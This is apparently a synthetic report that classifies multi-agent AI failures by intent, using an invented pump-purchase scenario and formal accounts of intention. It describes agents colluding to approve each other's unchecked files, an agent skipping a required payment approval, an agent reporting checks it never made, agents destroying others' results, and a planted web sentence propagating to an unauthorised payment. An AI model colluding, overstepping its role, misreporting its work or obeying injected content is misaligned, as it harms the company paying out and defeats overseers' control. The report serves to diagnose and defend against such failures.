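# Classifying failures of multi-agent AI systems by intent: collusion, rule violation, deception and unintended propagation

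## Four ways to reach the same failure

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents, each built on a large language model, that work on a task together and whose outputs affect one another. One agent may plan the work while others search the web, write code or move money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, drew on talks with companies in mid-2026. It found that deliberately connected agents were rare outside coding tools, where a lead agent already hands sub-tasks to worker agents that run in parallel.

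The operator of a multi-agent system can rarely tell from the damage alone what went wrong. A payment to the wrong account looks the same in the ledger whatever caused it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, warn that risk labels "identify consequences, not causes". Classification by intent looks for the cause by asking what each agent was trying to bring about. The agents may have worked together against their task. One agent may have broken the limits of its role, or misled another about the evidence. Or every agent may have been honest, and they passed along something that an outsider had planted. Published taxonomies divide failures in other ways. For example, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) summarises 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 recorded runs. No published taxonomy appears to have exactly these four classes,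 so the division is a synthesis.

### The vocabulary

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and messages. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and starts again. The model only produces text, so the software around it has to turn some of that text into actions. A tool call is a request for one of these actions, such as opening a file or paying an invoice.

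Yang and colleagues define a multi-agent system as two or more agents that are separately addressable and whose outputs can affect one another. The agents may all run on the same model. A single agent with a planning step and a checking step does not count.

The orchestrator is the agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard arrangement in which those other agents generally cannot see the whole task and depend on whatever the orchestrator tells them about it.

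A role constraint limits what an agent in a given role may do, decide, see or approve. Companies had such constraints long before they had AI agents. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice does not also approve it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, a trade-press article, describes the same rule for finance agents, where no single party can request, approve and execute a payment.

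A delegation chain is the sequence of agents through which a task, and the authority to carry it out, passes. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress that delegation involves more than dividing up a job, because the agent that takes on a part also acquires a right to act, and someone has to answer for the result. They worry about long chains in which each agent behaves as an "unthinking router". Access rules can limit a chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes forms of delegation that may pass through only a fixed number of steps, or that take effect only if several parties approve.

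Injected content is outside text that an agent reads as data but then follows as an instruction or accepts as fact. Agents inherit their vulnerability to it from their underlying language models, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) notes. According to *From Spark to Fire*, injected instructions can persist through several handovers between agents and do more damage far from the agent that first read them.

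A trace is the record of a run's messages, tool calls and, where available, the agents' written reasoning. Each agent has its own trace, and the trace of the whole system combines these with the messages sent between agents.

### One payment, four histories

In this invented example, a company needs forty replacement pumps and gives the order to a purchasing system of four agents. An orchestrator splits up the work. A researcher finds a supplier and vets it by looking the firm up in the official company register and confirming that the bank account belongs to it. A reviewer reads the researcher's file and approves or rejects it. A payer sends the money and is instructed not to pay a new supplier without the reviewer's approval. The researcher and reviewer swap jobs from one order to the next, so each regularly judges the other's work.

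In every version of the scenario, the trace ends with the same tool call, which sends $48,000 to an unvetted supplier. Discovering this late is a problem because the payment may be impossible to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues count financial trades among irreversible tasks and want stricter limits on them for that reason.

Suppose the researcher and the reviewer have made a deal. Both earn a score for every order they close, and vetting is slow. Two days earlier, the researcher offered the reviewer a deal to pass each other's files unread, and the reviewer accepted. On the pump order, the researcher leaves the vetting fields blank, the reviewer approves the file within a second, and the payer pays because it sees a valid approval. The reviewer's acceptance of the offer is the evidence to look for. A fast approval of a blank file proves little by itself, since the reviewer may just be careless.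 Yang and colleagues point out that two agents can also make matching mistakes simply because they share a model, a prompt or a source. Some collusion involves no such acceptance. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) counts it as implicit collusion when agents settle on a cooperative strategy without any direct communication.

To fix this, the operator can break up the pair by drawing each reviewer at random from a pool, closing the private channel between the two roles, and no longer scoring both agents on closed orders alone. Filtering messages for suspicious wording is less effective, because agents can still coordinate through messages that look harmless individually.

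In another version, the payer acts alone. It requests the reviewer's approval but gets an error because the reviewer is offline. In its written reasoning, the payer notes that a new supplier needs approval, that the reviewer is not answering, and that the factory wants the pumps by Friday, and then it pays. Because the payer restated the rule just before breaking it, the log suggests that it broke the rule knowingly. Without that restatement, the payer might simply have lost track of the rule, as agents sometimes do with instructions over long runs. An operator should still treat the restatement with some caution since, as Reid and colleagues warn, a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it acts on.

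The problem is that the rule is in the payer's instructions, which the payer can disregard. The operator should move it into the payment tool, which would refuse any call that lacks an approval. PYMNTS describes finance chiefs doing roughly this, tying each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account so that the agent cannot alter the transaction afterwards. Someone also has to decide what happens to an order when the reviewer is down. It could wait or go to a person.

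Now suppose the reviewer is online and conscientious. The researcher writes in its file that it found the firm in the register and confirmed the bank account. The reviewer reads the file, finds it complete and approves it in good faith. But the trace of the researcher's work shows only some web searches and a visit to the supplier's site. The missing calls to the register and the bank reveal that the researcher never made the checks it claimed. An operator who reads only the messages would miss this, because they show the procedure being followed correctly.

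Reid and colleagues describe a similar real case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, which the other agents then treated as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The account does not establish that o3 meant to mislead anyone, and such intent was not needed for the false belief to spread.

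The fix for the purchasing system is to put the evidence itself in the file. The tool should copy the register's reply directly into the file, without the researcher retyping it, and the reviewer should approve the reply and ignore the researcher's description of it. Shared files can also have a tag recording who made them and on what basis.

The last version has no offender inside the company. The supplier's web page contains a planted sentence that describes the firm as an existing supplier with clearance. The researcher summarises the page and includes the claim as a fact, without its source. The orchestrator sees only the summary, so it files the order as a repeat purchase, which needs no review, and tells the payer to go ahead. The payer obeys. Every handover looks proper to the agent that receives it. Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern in published attacks, where content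 under an attacker's control passes through honest specialists until it reaches an agent with a powerful tool. They attribute the failure to the loss of information about origin, purpose or scope along the chain. The web page text, as the researcher received it, identifies this version because the claim appears there before any agent has written it.

An operator would keep outside text labelled with its origin through every summary, and would make the payer check its authority again just before paying. Reid and colleagues state that output from an agent further up the chain does not prove authorisation. Here the payer could look the firm up in the company's own list of cleared suppliers, which no web page can edit.

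### Why the history matters

A fix that works in one of these cases may not work in another. If the payment tool requires the reviewer's approval for every firm missing from the cleared list, it stops the payer that skipped the review and the order that rested on a planted sentence. It doesn't stop the bargain or the invented check, because both have a valid approval on file. Requiring the register's reply to be included in the file catches the invented check. It also catches the bargain in this case, because the researcher had no reply to attach. In another bargain, the researcher might attach a damning reply, and the reviewer would approve the firm anyway, as agreed.

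These histories are easy to tell apart because they are invented. Reid and colleagues note that the record of a real run may have gaps, and that even in a complete record the decisive step may be hard to identify. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm grew out of many individually reasonable actions. Yang and colleagues add that a trace can show where harm spread without establishing which interaction caused it. To establish the cause, an investigator needs to compare the run with others that went differently.

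A classification by intent also needs a place for plain error. In a hypothetical supply chain from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and a procurement agent places rush orders for 105,000. No agents colluded or broke a limit, and no outsider planted anything. The forecast misrepresents the chart, which puts it on the edge of misleading representation, but it isn't deception because, as far as anyone can tell, the forecasting agent took the wrong number for the right one. Reid and colleagues judged at the time that most of the risk to organisations came from unreliable agents, and much less from strategic ones.

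The classification therefore depends heavily on intent, which is disputed because words like "agree", "know" and "mislead" normally describe people. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and say explicitly that they don't mean to imply human-like intent. The definitions below treat intent functionally, as a matter of what an agent's action depends on, and later sections test each definition against experiments and hard cases. The wording for collusion follows *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* but drops its condition that the agents benefit. The wording for propagation builds on Yang and colleagues, and the definitions of rule violation and deception are part of this report's synthesis.

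| Category | Working definition |
|---|---|
| Collusion | Two or more agents coordinate towards an aim that conflicts with the system's assigned objective or rules. |
| Opportunistic violation | An agent breaks a role constraint that it knows about because the situation makes the breach possible and useful, without a prior plan or an agreement. |
| Misleading representation of evidence | An agent's report gives its reader a false picture of what the agent found, checked or approved, and counts as deception only if the agent intended to cause a false belief that it did not itself hold. |
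| Unintended propagation | Injected content spreads through agents that do not share its author's aim, and the spread ends in an unsafe action. |

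## What it means for a language model agent to intend something

An operator can test for intent in the functional sense without settling whether a language model has a mind. If an agent would drop an action once the action no longer helped bring about some result, then it acted to get that result. Computer scientists have turned this idea into formal definitions and tests.

### Would the agent still do it?

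*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the rough rule that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Suppose a bystander pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one person. He would have pulled the lever even if that person were certain to survive, so by this rule he did not intend the death.

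The precise version needs a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and how each depends on the others. It also needs the probabilities that the agent assigns to events, and utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent prefers one result to another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU). An agent that did *a* intended to affect an outcome *O* if, for some alternative action *b*,

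EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* fixed at the value that *a* would have given it).

In other words, if the agent could have *O* for free, *b* would be at least as good as *a*.

In an invented example, a coding agent has to finish a software build tonight, but the disk is full. A shared cache takes up the space and also holds another agent's saved results. The coding agent can delete the cache, move it to another disk, or do nothing. Finishing the build is worth 10 points to it. Losing the other agent's results subtracts 2, because the coding agent's instructions mention looking after shared files. The effort of deleting subtracts 1 point, and the effort of moving subtracts 4. Deleting therefore scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, moving scores 10 − 4 = 6, and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent deletes the cache.

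If the build would finish whatever the agent did, doing nothing would score 10, more than the 7 for deleting the cache, so the agent would leave the cache alone. This shows that it intended to finish the build. If the other agent's results would vanish whatever happened, doing nothing would score −2 and the agent would still delete the cache. The loss of those results was therefore a side effect, although the agent fully expected it.

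The test is harder to apply when an agent has two reasons to act. Suppose the operator ranks agents against each other, so that finishing the build is worth 6 points and setting back the other agent is worth another 6. Deleting achieves both but loses a point, so it scores 11. If only the build were certain anyway, doing nothing would score 6, so the agent would still delete. The same is true if only the setback were certain. Checking one outcome at a time would therefore imply that the agent intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if certain anyway, would remove the agent's reason to act. If both outcomes were certain, doing nothing would score 12 and deleting 11, so the agent would not delete. It therefore intended both.

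What the agent intended also depends on which alternative and which variables the investigator chooses. So far the comparison has been with doing nothing. Moving the cache would also have finished the build, and with the original numbers, it differs from deletion in the effort it takes. If moving had taken only 1 point of effort, it would have scored 9 and beaten deletion, so by this comparison the agent intended to save itself work. The loss counts as a side effect only if "space is free" and "results are gone" are separate variables. If a single variable, "cache gone", covers both, then doing nothing would score 10 − 2 = 8 when that variable is made certain, and the agent intended the loss along with the free space.

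Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in a version of the trolley problem where the person's body stops the trolley, and they accept that intention is "very much model dependent". I take this as a reason for an investigator to write down the alternatives and variables before testing anything, since they are easy to choose afterwards to support a preferred verdict.

Blame works differently. Their degree of blameworthiness starts with δ, the amount by which the action made the harm more likely than an alternative would have. A factor then reduces it if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

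blame = δ × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

The modeller picks *N*, which must be greater than the effort any available action takes. The larger *N* is, the less the effort of an alternative reduces the agent's blame. With *N* = 10, the coding agent's blame for the lost results is 1 × (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7 relative to moving the cache, and 1 relative to doing nothing, which takes no extra effort. The definition uses the highest figure, so the agent can be fully to blame for a loss it didn't intend.

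### Testing without knowing the utilities

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep most of this approach but find a fault in how it identifies the result an agent intends. Their example is a recommender system that earns a point whenever a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the system but one it cannot influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition selects the best possible result, so it implies that the system intends the user to keep watching when the user is asleep, but not when it hooks an awake user with addictive content.

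Ward and colleagues' own definition gets this right. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. A sleeping user "watches" whatever the system does, so the system doesn't intend that. The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip either step if its result were already guaranteed.

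Nobody can observe a language model's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues add a definition based on behaviour. The investigator makes an outcome certain in the agent's actual surroundings and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. A change indicates that the agent intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. One trained agent ran past a coin placed directly in front of it and continued to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, whose training levels had coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

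Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention. In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It steered the conversation towards bananas and stopped when the user said the word, but kept going when the user said "apple".

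In one case where the test went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implied that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that GPT-4 recognised what it was translating only when the added sentence named the explosive. Ward and colleagues also allow that the sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Under either explanation, the sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the user already had the knowledge. A prompt that names the explosive without claiming that the user knows how to make it would be a useful control.

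The two definitions provably agree for an agent that chooses the best action under every such change and switches actions only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close to behaving this way, but concede that it is unclear how far language models do. Their GPT-4 results are demonstrations based on individual exchanges, so they show how the test works more than how reliable it is.

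### Purpose, knowledge and accident

The coding agent expected to destroy the other agent's results but did not aim to. Criminal law distinguishes this kind of harm from harm caused on purpose. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many US states have adapted, defines four grades of fault. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk. Proof of a higher grade also satisfies a requirement for a lower one.

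Strict liability ranks below all four and requires only that the agent caused the harm. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) includes it in a survey of how these grades might apply to software. In the disk example, the agent finished the build purposely and destroyed the results knowingly. If it had noticed that the cache might contain someone's work and deleted it anyway, it would have been reckless. If it had never looked, it would have been negligent. If another agent had labelled the folder as empty and the first agent had no reason to doubt the label, the first agent would only have caused the loss.

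Ashton expects algorithms to cause more harm as a side effect than as a goal, which makes knowledge an important grade of intent. Lawyers illustrate this grade with a man who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he knows that they will, and English law can treat this as murder. Under the formal definitions above, the deaths would be unintended. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) proposes a way to add such known side effects to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account.

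The law has no ready-made match for the four categories of multi-agent failure, but their working definitions imply the following grades.

| Category | Grade required | What the grade applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Purpose, in at least two agents | The shared aim |
| Opportunistic violation | Knowledge | The role constraint and the fact of breaking it |
| Misleading representation of evidence | Causation alone | The false picture that the report gives |
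| Deception, within that category | Purpose | The reader's false belief |
| Unintended propagation | Causation alone, for the agents that pass the content on | The unsafe action |

Collusion is broader than the crime of conspiracy, which Ashton describes as an agreement to commit an offence, because agents can coordinate without agreeing to anything. Opportunistic violation is narrower than lawbreaking. Ignorance of the law is generally no defence under the *Model Penal Code*, but a violation is not classed as opportunistic if the agent was ignorant of the rule. An agent that never received the rule may only need to be told it, while repeating the rule is a weak remedy for an agent that had it and broke it.

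"Knowledge" also needs a functional definition. Here, an agent knows a rule if it had access to the rule and its behaviour depends on the rule. If a paying agent requests approval whenever the reviewer is available, that behaviour is better evidence that it knows the approval rule than a line deep in its instructions.

The grades have critics. Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* contrasts them with a view, common among philosophers, that culpability depends on how an agent's reasoning responds to reasons. The functional test partly resembles that view, since it also examines what the agent responds to. But the classification is for finding causes, so we can use the grades without deciding how much punishment anyone deserves.

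### Where the aim came from

An agent's aim may be stated in its prompt, as in the banana game. The operator can find it by reading the prompt, and can test how it affects the agent's behaviour by deleting it and running the task again. If an operator instructs two agents to favour each other's bids, they may well collude, but the first thing to fix is the instruction.

Other aims form during the run. In a variant of the banana game, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it changed its approach once the user had done so. The two sources can be hard to tell apart, because a prompt that rewards speed makes skipping a check useful without asking for it. Ashton borrows the term "hard AI crime" from Abbott and Sarch for harmful conduct that an algorithm learned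 without instructions from its makers or owners. He warns that nobody may be criminally responsible for it.

Aims that depend on circumstances make it hard to tell opportunistic behaviour from planned behaviour. In an American case that Ashton discusses, a carjacker argued that he lacked the intent to kill because he threatened to do so only if the driver kept the keys. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. A language model's behaviour always depends on what it reads, so a tendency to skip review whenever the reviewer is offline could look like a plan made in advance. A workable test for a plan is whether the agent did anything beforehand to create the opportunity, such as taking the reviewer offline itself.

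The aim may also belong to a person outside the system. Suppose someone wants the other agent's results destroyed and plants a note describing the cache as out of date. The coding agent reads the note and deletes the cache to make room. If the results were going to vanish anyway, the agent would still delete the cache because it would still need the space, but the person who planted the note would have had no reason to write it. The test therefore attributes the destructive aim to that person. Criminal law has a similar doctrine called innocent agency. Ashton explains that someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is still guilty of it.

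### Older schemes and current ones

Engineers sorted failures by intent long before language models. In their 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a "fault" as the cause of an error and a "failure" as the point at which a system stops delivering correct service. They classify faults from eight viewpoints, including objective and intent, and judge 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely.

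A fault is malicious if someone introduced it in order to cause harm. Other faults are either mistakes, where a person did something without being aware of it, or bad decisions, where the person deliberately did the wrong thing but didn't intend the harm. For example, an operator makes a bad decision by deliberately violating a procedure without realising what damage could follow. This resembles an opportunistic violation, except that an agent committing one may foresee the damage. The taxonomy also separates accidents from incompetence, a distinction that matters for agents because they may fail at a task that is beyond their abilities.

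The psychologist James Reason made a similar distinction for human work in *Human Error* (1990). He separated slips and lapses, in which a person fails to carry out a sound plan correctly, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. He classed violations separately, as deliberate departures from the practices that keep a hazardous system safe, usually without any wish to cause harm. Better information may prevent a mistake, but a different remedy is needed when a worker knows the rule and breaks it because it is inconvenient.

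*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest current collection of AI risks, and its 2026 edition extracts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It codes each risk by the entity that causes it, by intent and by timing. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and unintentional if it is an unexpected one, with a third option where the source leaves this unclear. "Expected" covers both outcomes an agent aims for and outcomes it only foresees. The coding agent therefore destroyed its neighbour's results intentionally under this definition, but not under Ward and colleagues' definition. The difference matters little for a broad catalogue, but it matters a great deal to an operator who wants to know whether a bigger disk will solve the problem.

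Slattery and colleagues had enough information to code 1,480 of the risks this way. They acknowledge that many risks arise from human decisions and AI behaviour together. They found multi-agent risks in only 7% of frameworks. *Astra* (2026), another risk scheme, uses the same three fields and contrasts state-sponsored disinformation with a healthcare bot that spreads falsehoods because of poor data.

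Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the risks of highly capable general AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse and misalignment differ roughly in whether the harmful aim is a person's or the model's. The paper aims to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities from people who would abuse them, while for misalignment it relies on training and oversight to produce a better model, with system-level security in case that fails. Both sets of defences include access controls and monitoring, so failures with different causes can share some remedies.

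### The case for asking about intent

The argument for classifying by intent is that the same harm can have different causes, as the four histories of one payment showed, and that these causes recur under different conditions. In the disk example, the first coding agent stops deleting caches once it has enough space for the build, because doing nothing then scores 10 and deleting scores 7. With the same space, the agent that gains from a rival's setback still deletes them, because deleting scores 11 and doing nothing scores 6. An agent that aims at a harm will look for another way to cause it when one way is blocked, while a side effect tends to disappear once the agent has a better way to get what it wants.

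A repair works by removing the conditions that make a failure recur, so failures with different conditions need different repairs, and the wrong repair can do damage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with its users' goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a more obedient system is also more useful to someone with bad aims. They discuss far more powerful systems, but something similar could happen in a purchasing department. Training an agent to follow instructions more faithfully might stop it from skipping reviews but also make it easier to fool with a planted instruction.

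The last premise, that an operator can tell the causes apart often enough to justify the effort, is the weakest part of the argument. It can hold for a short run that is easy to repeat but fail for a long one with missing logs.

### Objections

Some researchers avoid the vocabulary of intent. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against describing AI systems with words like "believes" and "intends", and a paper on lying by language models that leaves intent out of its definition because the concept wasn't clear enough for such models. They answer that a behavioural test gives the word a meaning anyone can check, without any claim about an inner life. But the test is very permissive. They admit that it may ascribe intent to any system that adapts when its surroundings change, and that it suits a system better the more that system behaves like a rational agent. An investigator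 should therefore use the word sparingly for an agent whose behaviour changes with every rewording of the prompt.

Another complaint is that intent can't be observed, a problem courts have always had. Ashton quotes a trial judge who told an English jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent, and had to decide from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Ashton thinks algorithms may be easier to judge because people can inspect their internal predictions, though he notes that some learning systems never make explicit predictions about results. With language models, an investigator can also run the same agent through the same situation many times with one thing changed, which no court can do with a defendant. The explosives example shows how such a test can mislead, and the reliability of verdicts from real traces needs separate treatment.

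Immediate safety controls can largely ignore intent. A cap on payments, for example, limits the loss whether two agents are colluding or an honest agent has a bad summary. Intent becomes useful once the damage is under control and someone has to work out whether the failure will happen again. Engineers who study failure consider causes as well as outcomes. Avižienis and colleagues classify failures by their effects, such as wrong content, bad timing and severity, and faults by their causes, with intent as one criterion. They want designers to know the possible classes of fault so that they can decide which ones a system must withstand.

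The hardest objection to answer is that a group may have an aim that none of its members has. Suppose ten agents each pass work to whichever colleague answers fastest. Careful reviewers are slow, so they get less and less work, and the same happens to any careful reviewer the operator adds. The system seems to be trying to avoid review. But the functional test can also be applied to the whole group, and by that test neither the agents nor the group intends to avoid review. The agents would still send work to the fastest colleague if every piece of work were going to escape review anyway, so avoiding review is a side effect of choosing the fastest colleague.

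That reply won't cover every case, and it leaves open who is to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. Each one may reasonably believe that the others will overfish whatever he does, which makes his degree of blame very low. The group, treated as a single agent, has a degree of blame close to 1, because together the fishermen could have fished less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing the group's blame using an earlier measure of responsibility. Under that measure, each voter in an 11–0 decision gets 1/6, because five other votes would have to change before that voter's own became decisive. They say the question needs more research.

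If a group really did adapt to protect an aim that no member held, the case would not fit well into any of the four categories. Collusion, as defined here, requires at least two agents that hold the aim. An operator who called the case collusion would look for agents to separate, even though the fault might lie in how the system routes work or scores speed.

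## How published taxonomies sort multi-agent failures

Researchers sort failures to suit the people who will use the taxonomy. Developers want to know which part of a system to rebuild, and security teams want to know where an attacker could get in. Neither group always needs to know what an agent was trying to do, so most published taxonomies use intent for only some of their categories.

### Sorting by where the work breaks down

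The 14 failure modes in the first section come from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built it by studying teams of agents that wrote software, solved maths problems and operated everyday apps. The teams failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, depending on the system.

Six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five frameworks (software packages for running teams of agents). They started without any categories, labelled whatever had gone wrong, and refined the labels until further traces added nothing new. Once three annotators agreed closely on the definitions, a language model applied them to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks to show how common each failure mode was. The modes therefore come from the initial sample of about 150 traces.

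| Group | Failure modes and their shares |
|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%), repeating steps (15.7%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation (2.2%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), drifting off the task (7.4%), withholding information (0.85%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
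| Task verification | Stopping too early (6.2%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), incorrect verification (9.1%) |

The percentages add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, and not of runs.

The mode relevant to opportunistic violation is disobeying the role specification, which covers any failure to keep to a role's responsibilities and limits. In one example from ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, the agent playing the chief product officer ended a discussion without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. The label would be the same whether the product officer misunderstood its role, lost track of the rule or found the rule inconvenient. Cemri and colleagues list poor system design, poor prompts and the limits of the model as deeper causes of disobedience, but they don't ask whether the agent knew the rule.

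The researchers changed the workflow so that the chief executive had the final say, which contributed to a 9.4% rise in task success. They didn't need to find out why the other agent had ended the discussion. Designers may not need to know why an agent misused its power to make a decision if they can take that power away.

"Information withholding" is less deliberate than its name suggests. In the published example, an agent that operates a phone app doesn't tell its supervisor what format a username needs. The supervisor doesn't ask, and the login repeatedly fails. Cemri and colleagues attribute such failures to agents' poor grasp of what other agents need to know. They also warn that different causes of missing information can look alike, such as one agent withholding it, another ignoring it, or the system losing it. All of these are faults in communication or memory, so an agent that deliberately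 concealed information would have to get the same label as one that forgot to share it.

MAST is also limited by its definition of failure, which covers only runs that do not achieve their task objective. Suppose the payer in the pump example skips the review, but the supplier is genuine and the pumps arrive by Friday. Under MAST's definition, this run is not a failure. An operator would still want to know about the skipped review, because the next supplier might not be genuine.

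The scheme works well for its intended purpose. Cemri and colleagues compared ChatDev with MetaGPT, a similar framework, on the same programming tasks. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures in the first two groups but 1.56 times as many in verification, so MetaGPT's developers would know to work on its checks. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), likewise sorts failures by system structure, stage of execution and causal lifecycle. It focuses on finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure, which an investigator can do without considering the agent's aims.

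### Sorting by what the agents want

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to classifying failures by intent. It sorts them by the agents' goals and by how people want the system to behave. Agents miscoordinate if they have the same goal but fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars try to avoid each other and swerve to the same side. They are in conflict if they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. They collude if they cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

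A goal in this sense is broader than an intention. Two agents may share the goal of closing orders, but that alone doesn't show that either approved a particular file to help the other. An evaluator can compare the agents' goals before the system runs, but can apply the functional test of intent only once there is an action to examine.

The researcher and reviewer who traded approvals also show why this report defines collusion more widely. They work for one company, which wants them to cooperate on most things but act independently on approvals. People also rely on agents to act independently outside markets. Hammond and colleagues recognise this when they discuss their taxonomy's implications for AI safety, listing collusion as a threat to safety schemes that set AI systems against each other.

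Deception and propagation appear at another level of their scheme. Besides the failure modes, they describe seven risk factors that can lead to them:

- information asymmetries
- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency
- multi-agent security

Private information makes deception possible, among other things, and error propagation is a network effect. Hammond and colleagues treat factors like these as largely independent of the agents' incentives. For example, private information can cause miscoordination between agents that want the same thing and conflict between agents that don't.

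That arrangement makes sense for forecasting, where deception matters because of what it leads to. But an operator who finds an invented register check in a file already has a problem, whether or not conflict follows.

The payer that skips a review on its own has no obvious place in the scheme, since its failure doesn't depend on how its goals relate to another agent's. But a group that pursues an aim none of its members holds, the difficult case at the end of the last section, would fit this scheme better than it fits the four categories. It would belong under emergent agency, where Hammond and colleagues include goals that arise from a combination of harmless systems.

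### Sorting by how an attack gets in

Security researchers usually start with an adversary. Yang and colleagues describe a failure as a route from the adversary's starting position, through one or more interactions, to the damage. The adversary may control outside content, act as an ordinary user, control one or more agents, or control shared infrastructure such as the orchestrator.

There are six kinds of interaction. Material can enter the system, pass between agents in messages, be stored in state such as memories and plans, lead an agent to use its authority, or feed into a group decision. The sixth kind is monitoring and intervention, which an attacker can also interfere with.

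The planted sentence in the pump example follows such a route, from outside content through the agents' messages to the payer's use of its authority. Yang and colleagues would call the result a transitive authorisation failure, in which instructions or authority pass between agents and have effects beyond their original purpose or scope. The other six risks in their scheme are containment failure, loss of independence, corrupted group decisions, redirected goals, leaks between agents, and loss of availability.

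Collusion, in which agents secretly coordinate, falls under loss of independence, a category that also includes agents that share a model or a poisoned source. This grouping makes sense for someone deciding how much to trust a vote, because five agents that read the same false page provide little more evidence than one. It is less helpful for choosing a repair, because drawing reviewers at random breaks up a colluding pair but doesn't fix a source that every reviewer reads.

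In this framework, intent belongs mainly to the adversary. If a payer skips a review of its own accord, there is no separate adversary, so an investigator must either treat the payer as the adversary or leave the case out. Yang and colleagues found plenty of work on how malicious influence spreads and how attackers manipulate group decisions, but little direct evidence on attacks that redirect agents' goals or exhaust shared resources.

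Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, first version, April 2025) uses simpler criteria to arrange 27 failure modes in a grid. One axis separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. The other separates failures new to agents from those that already occurred in other AI systems.

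A security team can use the grid to see which tests to add to its existing ones, but the grid doesn't sort failures by an agent's reasons. The planted sentence could go under cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's term for outside content that changes a model's behaviour, or under loss of data provenance.

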